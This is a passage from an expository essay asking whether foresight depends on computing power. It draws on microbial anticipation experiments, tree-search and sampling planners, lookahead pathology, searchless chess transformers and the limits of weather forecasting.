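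Each cell responds to the current glucose level, which gives early warning because glucose runs down gradually and is low before it is gone. The sensor on the outside wall of the cold house works in the same way. Wang and colleagues kept 15 strains in a constant mixture with little glucose and plenty of galactose, and found that the strains that prepared early were those whose galactose genes were already partly active there. This activity accounted statistically for 77% of the variation in preparation time.

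The early response is a disadvantage while glucose lasts and helps only later, which suggests anticipation rather than a reaction to low glucose. There is also some evidence that selection can produce such anticipation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which yeast that had evolved to cope with sudden shifts from glucose to maltose had acquired the same kind of early gene activity, with the same kind of drawback.

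### Clocks and schedules

Some changes are so regular that a cell can anticipate them without an outside cue. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have an internal clock with a period of about 24 hours. According to Tagkopoulos and colleagues, such a clock can allow a cell to prepare its photosynthetic machinery before sunrise. In 2005, Masato Nakajima and colleagues reproduced the clock's rhythm in a test tube with only three proteins and a supply of chemical energy.

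The clock can also help cyanobacteria prepare for winter. Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) found in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* that cyanobacteria became more resistant to cold after several short, winter-like days, but only if their clock was intact. These cells can divide every five or six hours, so the benefit goes to distant descendants of the cells that detected the shortening days.

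A simulation shows anticipation with even less biological machinery. Van Dijk, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting the hand that feeds*, first evolved 16 kinds of virtual microbe for about 10,000 generations in an environment where food varied at random. They then put the microbes through serial transfer, a laboratory routine in which the experimenter regularly removes most of the population (here 90%) and gives the rest fresh food.

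After 800 transfers, every kind had adjusted its growth to the schedule. Some populations kept their cells large enough to divide the moment food arrived. Others grew as fast as they could, and their cells had shrunk almost to the smallest viable size by the next transfer. Some populations fit the schedule without gene regulation, through their rates of eating and growing alone. When van Dijk and colleagues stopped the transfers, the evolved populations died out soon after the first missed one, while their ancestors survived much longer.

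### Slime mould and the missing pulse

All the anticipation described so far took generations to arise. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell that crawls about a centimetre an hour, seems to pick up a rhythm within one lifetime. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air. Three times, at equal intervals, they made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes, and each time the mould slowed down. After the third time, they kept the air warm and humid.

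Many of the moulds slowed down again when a fourth pulse would have come. Their average speed over 43 trials dropped significantly at that point, compared with 39 controls that had received no pulses. In a larger set of 121 trials with pulses an hour apart, 30% of the moulds slowed at one missing pulse, 20% at two and 10% at three, while 40% did not slow at the right time. A crawling mould's speed varies anyway, so some of these slowdowns were probably coincidences, and the averaged speeds are better evidence. The effect appeared at all seven intervals tested, from 30 to 90 minutes.

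The slowdowns stopped after a few missing pulses. A single new pulse hours later could bring them back at the old interval. Saigusa and colleagues compare this to recall but doubt whether the mould really has that ability, because the effect appeared with hourly pulses but not with pulses 40 or 80 minutes apart.

Their explanation of the behaviour uses chemical oscillators, processes in the cell that rise and fall at many different rates. Pendulums of different lengths hanging from one beam would behave similarly. If someone shakes the beam once a second, the pendulums that naturally swing once a second fall into step and go on swinging together for a while after the shaking stops. In the model, each oscillator has a phase θ, which runs from 0 to 1 over a cycle, and a natural frequency ω:

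dθ/dt = ω + ε·H(t)·sin(2πθ) + noise

H is 1 during a dry pulse and 0 otherwise, and ε sets how strongly the pulse acts. The sine term pushes every oscillator towards θ = 0.5, the phase at which it slows the mould most. Oscillators whose natural period matches the interval get the same push at the same point of every cycle, so they gather at that phase. One interval after the last pulse they reach it together again, and the mould slows. Because their frequencies differ slightly, they then drift apart and the rhythm disappears from the mould's speed. But oscillators with exactly the same frequency stay in step as a group, and a single new pulse can line the groups up again.

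The oscillators in this model do not affect one another, but real ones can interact through the flowing protoplasm. *On coupled oscillator dynamics and incident behaviour patterns in slime mould Physarum* (Mayne, Jones and colleagues, 2016) discusses the mould's response to periodic stimuli in terms of interacting oscillators.

Whether oscillators rule out learning depends on how learning is defined. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, distinguishes a broad sense of learning, in which experience changes behaviour, from a narrow one that requires classical conditioning or a change in the rules behind the behaviour. The mould learns in the broad sense, and the oscillators would be how it does so. In the narrow sense, learning and oscillators are competing explanations, because oscillators continue a rhythm without connecting one event to another. An experimenter could test between them by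 giving a harmless signal before each dry pulse and varying the intervals between pulses at random. Oscillators alone would have no rhythm to pick up, so a mould that slowed at the signal would have learned to connect it with the dry pulse.

It is also unclear whether the slowing prepares the mould for anything. Saigusa and colleagues did not test whether it helps the mould survive dry air. They point out that conditions rarely recur every 30 to 90 minutes in nature, and take this as a sign that the mould has a general ability to learn rhythms. It could equally mean that the rhythm is a by-product of oscillators the mould needs for crawling, and until someone measures a benefit, there is little reason to prefer their explanation.

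| Case | No use at the time of the cue | One way only | Raises fitness later | Lost when the sequence ends | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, warmth before low oxygen | Yes | No | Not measured directly | Yes, largely | Tagkopoulos and colleagues |
| *E. coli*, lactose before maltose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mitchell |
| Yeast, low glucose before none | Yes, and costly | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Wang and colleagues |
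| Slime mould, dry pulses | Probably | Does not apply | Not tested | Yes, within hours | Saigusa and colleagues |

### How common is it?

Researchers chose most of these cases because they expected to find anticipation in them. Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues searched more systematically in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* (*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*, 2013). They grew it in 15 conditions, measured which genes were active in each, and disabled genes to find out which ones it needed. If it used condition A to anticipate condition B, it should have made genes that it needed only in B more active in A.

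Two of 203 pairs of conditions showed this pattern significantly, and Price and colleagues had simpler explanations for both. In one, a mixture of amino acids seemed to prepare the bacteria for gelatin, but gelatin consists of chains of amino acids, and the bacteria probably could not tell the two foods apart. In the other, food with oxygen seemed to prepare them for a different food without oxygen, perhaps because oxygen had already begun to run low in the culture.

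This result is some evidence against anticipation, but it is limited. The 203 pairs came from a laboratory's list of media and stresses rather than a sequence the bacterium meets in the wild, so most of them gave it nothing to anticipate. Price and colleagues add that, in many cases, theory predicts an early response so small that their method could miss it. They conclude that anticipation does not strongly shape gene activity across the genome, but leave open whether it occurs at all.

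Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, used conditions that occur in sequence. They used published measurements of where seven carbon sources are most abundant in the gut to predict which sources should switch on the genes for others. The bacteria matched 67% of the expected anticipatory responses. This is only modest support, since guessing whether gene activity would go up or down would match half. The match was 83% for carbon sources with similar distributions in the gut, but there the bacteria needed only to respond to sources that occur together.

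In one of the mismatches, galactose switched the maltose genes off, although it should have switched them on because galactose is abundant early in the gut and maltose late. Rai and colleagues caused random mutations with a chemical, screened 455 colonies, and found mutants in which galactose did switch the maltose genes on. In three of them, they traced this response to a mutation in a single gene or its control region, and repairing the mutation restored the normal response. The missing response could therefore have evolved easily, but in competition the mutants' fitness was 12 to 20% below that of normal bacteria, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. Rai and colleagues conclude that preparing for maltose in this way does more harm than good. Part of the fitness loss may have another source, because chemical mutagenesis usually leaves further mutations, and one of the affected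 genes, *crp*, controls many functions besides maltose use.

### Did evolution do the computing?

A bacterium that turns down respiration when it warms up does hardly any work at that moment that could be called prediction. The objection is that evolution did the work beforehand, and a simulation by Tagkopoulos and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much work each does. They evolved networks of virtual genes and proteins in a world where food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not after both together. The fittest network had nine components and 31 links, and needed only 11 of those links. Yet no network in the population had a stable solution for the first 1,100 rounds of the simulation.

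Real cells can evolve anticipation more quickly. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) describes yeast that repeatedly received caffeine, a harmless cue, and then a toxin. According to the Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017), the yeast came to use caffeine as a warning within as few as 50 generations. In a culture of ten million cells, 50 generations amount to half a billion cell lives, which is still a lot of trial and error to link one cue to one toxin.

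In another experiment, Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose followed by heat every day for three months, but no link between the two evolved. Instead, the bacteria became more resistant to heat at all times. In the caffeine experiment, the researchers had prevented this by including periods that selected against permanently resistant yeast.

Microbes pass the first test of separation, good anticipation with little computing power, only for run-time computation. They inherited the results of a very large search by natural selection, which counts as prior computation even though no one intended it. Someone who holds that foresight is separate could object that selection involves no foresight, since it just kills the unprepared, and that no single cell ever did the calculation. If only the individual's computing power counts, as Kubryak and colleagues propose, the microbes are evidence for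 their view.

Even at run time, the machinery involved is small only in comparison with a brain. Lyon points out that a single *E. coli* cell has more than 10,000 chemical receptors. The slime mould model has a thousand oscillators at each of 441 frequencies. No one has shown how much of this machinery the anticipation needs.

### Tied to one sequence

The other objection is that a microbe can anticipate only the sequence of changes it evolved under. Warm *E. coli* in a well-aired flask reduces its respiration even though oxygen is available, and the virtual microbes die when a transfer does not happen. A person who learns that the train times have changed can leave earlier the next day, but a bacterium cannot revise a wrong link between one change and the next. Its descendants will do so only if selection favours the right mutations.

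This objection applies less to the slime mould, because it coped with seven different intervals that its ancestors probably did not meet regularly. But it can adjust only to a change in the interval. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it could learn that warmth comes before low oxygen, or lactose before maltose.

Anticipating more sequences probably takes more machinery. Some molecule has to link each cue to a set of genes, and if the right response depends on combinations of cues, the number of cases multiplies, as it did in the heating controller's table. Price and colleagues note that only 4.2% of the proteins in a typical bacterium are likely to be transcription factors, which switch genes on and off. They argue that most genes therefore have to depend on signals unrelated to their function, and that many are active when they do harm. If they are right, a bacterium's limited capacity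 to process information, which is very like computing power, restricts how well it can prepare and the range of changes it can anticipate.

But within one species, anticipation can vary without any obvious difference in machinery. Wang and colleagues' yeast strains have the same set of galactose genes but start using them hours apart, because they respond to different levels of glucose. The *E. coli* that evolved on the reversed schedule were fewer than a hundred generations removed from their ancestors, but had lost most of the old link. These cells pass the third test, differences in anticipation at equal computing power, if we assume that such close relatives have equal computing power, which nobody has measured.

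The galactose case does not pass the second test, which looks for much computing power with poor anticipation, even if we count millions of years of evolution as computing power. The test requires an incentive to look ahead, and according to Rai and colleagues' measurements, *E. coli* had none.

The fourth test would need both quantities for many species. A rough measure of one already exists in the "bacterial IQ" formula Lyon mentions, which is based on the size of a genome and the share of it that codes for processing signals. The other measure would be a count of the sequences each species can anticipate, with controls like Mitchell's for every sequence. So far biologists have tested only a handful of sequences in a few species.

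## How much computation does it take to look further ahead?

Natural selection prepared *E. coli* and yeast for particular sequences of changes. An agent facing a situation it is not prepared for can plan instead. Machines typically plan by tree search, but the computation required rises so steeply with how far ahead the machine searches that a far more powerful computer may look only slightly further ahead.

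### Searching a tree

A chess program that searches exhaustively lists every legal move in the current position. For each move, it works out the resulting position, lists the opponent's replies, and continues for a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player). It then scores the last positions, for example by counting the pieces, and works backwards using a procedure called minimax. Each earlier position takes the highest score among the positions that follow it if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. The program then plays the move with the highest score.

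If every position allows b moves, there are b positions after one ply, b² after two and b^d after d. Assume that b is 35 in chess. That makes 1,225 positions after two plies, 1.5 million after four and 1.8 billion after six. A machine that can examine a billion positions per move gets just under six plies deep. A machine 1,000 times faster gets just under eight, and the gain is the same from any starting depth:

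log(1,000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9 plies

So the faster machine looks ahead by one more move for each player.

Pruning lets a program search further ahead with the same computation. Once the program has found a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the ideal case, where the program always tries the best move first, the number of positions falls to roughly b^(d/2), the first machine gets nearly twelve plies deep, and the 1,000-fold speed-up adds about four plies instead of two. But a program that always tried the best move first would hardly need to search. Real programs guess which moves to try first, and the quality of those guesses comes from a designer or from training, which is computation done in advance.

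The number of cases to consider does not always grow exponentially as a system looks further ahead. Suppose the controller in the cold house decides every minute from 5:00 to 7:00 whether the boiler should run. There are 2^120 possible schedules, or about 10^36. But if we ignore heat loss, the temperature depends only on how many minutes the boiler has run, so a program that merges schedules with equal totals has only 7,381 cases to consider. The controller avoids even this search by doing a single division. In chess, different move orders can also lead to the same position, but not often enough to reduce the search nearly as much.

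### Planning under chance

In many environments, unlike in chess, a single action can lead to thousands of different states, and a full tree would need a branch for each. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner can leave out nearly all of these branches. It needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The planner runs the simulator C times for each of its b actions, then repeats this from every sampled state until it reaches depth d. It values the last states at zero and works backwards, averaging over the C samples for each action and choosing the action with the highest average.

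The computation required is of the order of (b·C)^d. This expression does not include the number of states in the environment, and C does not depend on that number either. The planner only has to estimate the average value of what follows an action, and a random sample estimates an average about as well when there are a million possible outcomes as when there are a thousand. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country does not need many more people than a poll of a city.

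However, the computation still grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total cannot exceed 10. For a result within 1 of the best possible, the formulas that Kearns and colleagues give require a depth of 79 and more than 10^870 samples. The researchers suggest sampling less at the deeper levels, which cuts the running time to its square root, but that would still leave about 10^435 samples.

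Those figures are the number of samples needed for the guarantee, and a planner may do well with far fewer. But Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every environment. Their example is a tree with two branches at every step and a reward at just one of its 2^d ends, chosen at random. Nothing on the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to keep trying ends until it finds it. No better algorithm can reduce this computation, which is about the strongest argument for the view that computing power sets the limit on foresight. Yet once someone has found the reward, the route takes only d left-or-right choices to write down, and an agent given those choices needs almost no computation to reach the reward.

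### Environments with clues

Few environments hide their rewards that well. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 video games and grid worlds in which every action has one definite result, and computed a full table of states for each. They wanted to know why trial-and-error learning succeeds in some of these games and fails in others. Their answer starts from a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with random actions to the end of the game, and repeats this m times. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average score and goes on to the next step. They define the effective horizon as

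H = k + log_b(m)

using the smallest values that give the algorithm an even chance of finding the best way to play. (This differs from the 1/(1 − g) that other researchers call the effective horizon, which depends on the agent's discount factor and not on the game.) In a game of T steps the algorithm needs T²·b^H steps of experience. The worst case is about T·b^T/2, so what matters is how much smaller H is than T.

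It is often much smaller. In 104 of the 155 games, the action with the best average score when followed by random play is also the best when followed by perfect play, so looking one step ahead is enough if those averages are accurate. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps for this game, but two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

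The effective horizon can be short even when the reward is far away. In some games, each right action adds a point to a total that the player receives only at the end. A right first move then raises the average final score even if the rest of the play is random, so a program can identify it without planning the rest. But if only one sequence of actions earns anything, as in the tree with the hidden reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

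Laidlaw and colleagues checked their measure against the number of steps PPO needed in the games it solved. The rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The measure doesn't cover games of chance, and it ignores a learner's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Calculating it also requires the full table of states, so researchers can't use the effective horizon to estimate in advance how much computing power a new problem will need. But it explains why two problems of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* applies a similar approach to planners that already have an accurate model, and identifies features of the rewards and the environment's dynamics that limit how much reward a planner can lose by using a short horizon.

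### Looking further with a poor model

All this assumes that the planner has a correct simulator. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that have to learn their model from limited data. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and built a model of each from a few short runs of random behaviour. They then calculated the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) for each model under various discount factors, and tested these policies in the true environment with a discount factor of 0.99.

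Using a discount factor of 0.99 for planning as well gave worse results than using a shorter horizon. Losses were high for planners that hardly looked ahead, fell as the horizon grew, and then rose again. The best discount factor averaged well below 0.99 and rose as the data increased from 5 runs to 50.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. A planner with a discount factor of 0 ignores later states, so only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about those states. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the model's predictions. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The more such policies there are, the more likely the planner is to choose one because of an error in the model, just as the best of 256 investment funds over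 one year is more likely to have been lucky than the better of two.

A faster computer would not have helped these planners, because they had already solved their models exactly. Only more data made a longer horizon worthwhile, so their foresight was limited by information rather than computing power. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow so quickly that even a lot of data helps little.

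In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues limited computation instead. They gave a planner an accurate simulator for RockSample, a standard test problem, and capped the number of simulated runs it could make before each decision. An intermediate planning depth again earned the most reward, but the best depth increased as they raised the cap from 5,000 runs to 20,000 and then to 100,000. Computing power does determine how far ahead a planner can usefully look when it predicts the future by sampling.

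### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Deeper search can also worsen a program's choices when the rules are fully known. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau reported an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the program's choice "more and more random" (*Pathology on Game Trees*). Donald Beal and Judea Pearl analysed the same effect, which became known as look-ahead pathology.

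A small example shows how it can arise. Suppose that every position allows two moves, that a winning player always has exactly one move that keeps the win, and that the program misjudges one position in ten at random. If it looks one ply ahead, it compares the two moves and picks at random when they look equal, so it chooses the winning move 90% of the time.

With a two-ply search, the program judges each move by the positions one level further down. If a position is lost for the player to move, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program mistakes the lost position for a win if it misjudges either of these, which has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of happening. Its error rate on winning positions drops slightly, to 9%, but overall it now finds the right move only 86% of the time. This falls to 77% at four plies and 67% at six, while a coin toss would give 50%. Accuracy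 falls because minimax treats every estimate as exact and selects the highest or lowest, which is often wrong.

Chess programs don't usually have this problem. A player who is a rook ahead will normally still be ahead two moves later, whereas the errors and outcomes in the example are scattered at random. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found the pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation with few distinct scores, though they also found it in certain parts of chess. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, showed that the effect disappears from the mathematics when the evaluation error is modelled appropriately, so some of the early results may reflect how researchers modelled the error. The pathology doesn't require an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much*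 investigates it in programs that find paths on the maps of commercial computer games.

Many newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. It grows the tree one position at a time, mostly below moves that have scored well so far, and values each position by the average of the scores below it. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested it on artificial games. In these games, a winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses the win with a fixed probability called the critical rate (1 in the two-move example). At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting they tried, but at 0.5 the effect almost vanished.

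They also proved that at a critical rate of 1, the search can get worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly, as long as it explores all the moves evenly enough. Far down the tree, wins and losses occur in nearly the same proportions below a good move as below a bad one, so averaging hides the difference. When Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled real chess positions, 40 to 50% had a critical rate above 0.9, according to a strong chess program. Search still makes chess programs much stronger, so a high critical rate cannot be enough on its own to make search worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications.

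These games only weakly pass the second test of separation (much computing power with poor anticipation), because someone with a fast machine can always stop the search early. Extra computing power does harm only when a designer assumes that deeper search is better. Jiang and colleagues chose the horizon for each dataset by testing candidates on held-out data, and came close to the best fixed horizon at every dataset size.

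### Paying in advance

A planner that values the last states in its tree at zero has to search a long way before it reaches any rewards. Kearns and colleagues point out that it could use estimates of those states' values instead. If the estimates were perfect, looking one step ahead would be enough, and the problem becomes getting good estimates beforehand.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by training. He used the game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. His programs learned by AlphaZero's method, in which a neural network proposes moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network trains on the improved moves from games the program plays against itself. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest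 board, he then varied their search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

Ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much at run time. A network trained with a hundred times the computation could therefore examine a single position and play as well as a weaker network that examined about 225. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at run time than in training. He suggests that the two amounts are comparable because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

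Training a program more so that it can search less reduces total computation only if the program plays many games. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), one of Jones's networks used about 4.1 million operations for each position it searched, so a 512-position search takes some 2.1 billion. Suppose a designer increases training from 10^16 operations to 10^17, roughly the most that Jones used, and so cuts the computation for each search by a factor of fifteen. Each move then takes about 2 billion fewer operations, and the program must play 46 million moves, or more than a million games, to offset the extra training. Better-trained players often have larger networks too, which would raise that number.

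The rate of improvement from added computation probably differs from game to game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar rates for training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but a different rate for Jones's Hex data.

The computation needed for training also grows exponentially. In Jones's experiments, the training computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, which is more than a 100,000-fold increase from 3×3 to 9×9.

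### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search altogether. They took 10 million human games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading search program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without working through any replies.

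The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly the same as AlphaZero with search. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

Against other programs on Lichess its rating was just 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, among them that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and that the two groups of players have ratings that are hard to compare. They also held a tournament between programs, with these ratings:

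| Network | Playing without search | Comparable program with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, which supplied its training data) |

Search added 410 to 480 rating points, enough for the searching program to score about nine points out of ten. One of the transformer's weaknesses was finishing won games. Its training data valued every forced mate at 100%, so it could not distinguish mate in three from mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until the win was gone. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the network's games still involved some search.

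The network also used a lot of computation to play. It runs once for each of about 30 legal moves and reads 79 symbols each time. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per symbol, one move takes about 1.3 trillion operations. Ruoss and colleagues concede that their models are impractically slow. Their result separates foresight from explicit search, but it doesn't show run-time computation falling, as Jones's exchange does. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside networks of this kind, so "without search" means only that no programmer wrote a search for the network to run.

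Later networks are stronger and need less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer from the team behind Leela Chess Zero. Versions about the size of Ruoss and colleagues' models beat those models with fewer operations. In one position, the transformer finds the only move that holds a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break down. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level while running only once per move. It won all five of its games against one human player rated above 2100, though this is a small test.

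The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

The searchless players and Jones's well-trained networks pass the first test of separation on run-time computation but not on total computation. Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days (24 years) on a single processor to produce the transformer's training data, and training the transformer took further computation. Much of the transformer's foresight is the stored result of Stockfish's searches, much as the bacteria's is the stored result of selection. Foresight takes little total computation only where the environment makes prediction easy, as in the cold house or in games with a short effective horizon.

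Prior and run-time computation also stop being interchangeable when the rules change. Suppose stalemate, now a draw, became a win for the player who delivers it. A programmer could change that rule in Stockfish in minutes, and its search would find the new wins immediately, even if some of its evaluations were out of date. The transformer would keep avoiding stalemate in won positions until someone retrained it on new data.

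## Where does more computing power stop buying foresight?

A chess program knows the position and the rules exactly, so a faster computer can always search a little further ahead. Weather forecasters have only an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and an approximate model of how it changes. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the estimate grow until the forecast is no better than a guess, and past that point a faster computer doesn't help.

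### The prediction horizon

Let e be the error in the estimate of the present, and suppose that errors grow in proportion to their size at a rate L per day. After t days the error is e·exp(Lt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerated size D, which happens at the time T when e·exp(LT) = D. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/L) ln(D/e)

If errors double every two days, their exponential growth rate L is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If a temperature forecast starts 0.25 °C off and the largest acceptable error is 4 °C, the error can double four times, so the forecast's horizon is 8 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements adds ln(10)/L, or about 6.6 days.

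Computing power is missing from the formula because the formula assumes a perfect model. Real models leave things out, and so they add error of their own as the forecast runs. If a model adds m per day, the horizon becomes

T = (1/L) ln((D + m/L) / (e + m/L))

For the temperature forecast, this gives:

| Initial error | Model adds 0.087 °C a day | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 °C | 6.2 days | 8.0 days |
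| 0.025 °C | 7.9 days | 14.6 days |

If the starting estimate stays the same, a faster computer can only remove model error, by running a more detailed model. That adds at most 1.8 days of foresight here, and any speed beyond what that requires adds nothing. Better measurements add only 1.7 days with a poor model, compared with 6.6 days with a good one. Making both improvements adds 8.4 days, more than twice the sum of the gains from making each alone.

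In the atmosphere, better measurements extend forecasts even less than the first formula implies. Errors in small features such as gusts and single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger features. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds 6.6 days and each further one adds half as much as the one before, all the improvements together cannot add more than 13.2 days. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, described a limit of this kind in 1969, and meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks. Forecasters can still predict that next July will be warmer than next January, but they need only a table of past averages to do so.

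### A day per decade

In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet report that forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If errors double every two days, gaining a day means cutting the error at any given range by about 30%.

The gain came from faster computers, more observations (many of them from satellites) and better methods. Halving the distance between a model's horizontal grid points quadruples the number of points, and because the time step usually has to halve as well, the model needs eight times the computation. Between 1993 and 2013, the fastest supercomputer became several hundred times faster each decade, while forecasts gained one day of lead time per decade.

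Some of that computation went into estimating the present. Measurements leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, so weather centres use data assimilation, in which a computer searches for the starting state that lets the model best reproduce recent observations. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, cite evidence that where observations are sparse, this procedure carries the model's errors into the starting state. A better model can therefore reduce e as well as m without any new measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also run forecasts for past decades with one fixed system, so that only the observations change. In the northern hemisphere, these forecasts improved much more slowly than the centre's operational ones, which suggests that most of the gain there came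 from better models and better use of the observations.

### Learned weather models

Since 2022, neural networks have made it possible to improve weather forecasts without more computation at run time. A learned weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then repeats this on its own output. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the best physical models on many common measures, at ranges from days to two weeks, with orders of magnitude less computation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. When ECMWF put its own learned model into operation in February 2025, it estimated that each forecast used about a thousandth of the energy of one from its physical model.

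Learned weather models depend on a great deal of computation done before they run. They are usually trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by running a physical model with a grid of about 31 km and continually correcting it with observations. The learned models therefore store the results of heavy physical simulation, much as the chess network without search stores the results of Stockfish's calculations. Like that network, they pass the first test of separation (good anticipation with little computing power) only if we count just the computation done at run time. They also pass it only as forecasters, because a forecast by itself doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

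But stored simulation cannot explain why the networks beat the kind of model that produced their data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks do better because the data leave out some detail. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. In the full system, the fast variables determine how quickly errors grow in the slow ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned the average effect of the fast ones without their rapid error growth. Errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system, and it forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than a network trained on everything. Leaving out detail had therefore reduced L in the horizon formula.

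The same group then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0, although the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often to cover the same period. Some of this loss may come from errors accumulating over many more steps, but the extra run-time computation still made the forecast worse. The chaos of the atmosphere did not cause the difference, because it is the same for both versions.

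The omission has drawbacks. In physical models, very small disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the usual learned models they grow slowly and steadily, as if Lorenz's limit did not exist. Learned models are also less reliable for unprecedented extremes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which physical models forecast record-breaking events better. When the weather leaves the range of a network's training data, the network has few relevant examples, while the equations of a physical model still apply.

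### Thirty-day hindcasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) seemed to show that the two-week limit was wrong. It reported skilful hindcasts, which are forecasts of weather that has already happened, to at least 33 days. The researchers knew the outcome and used GraphCast to work out what small changes to the starting state would have led to it. If such a state exists, better measurements might have found it at the time, and real forecasts could one day reach as far.

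The changes may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the average error fell by at most 21% (on day 4), compared with 86% over ten days in GraphCast. In their 2026 experiments, they left the starting state alone and adjusted a small part of GraphCast's network for each forecast. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state, so a good fit to later weather isn't enough to tell whether the starting state or the network was wrong.

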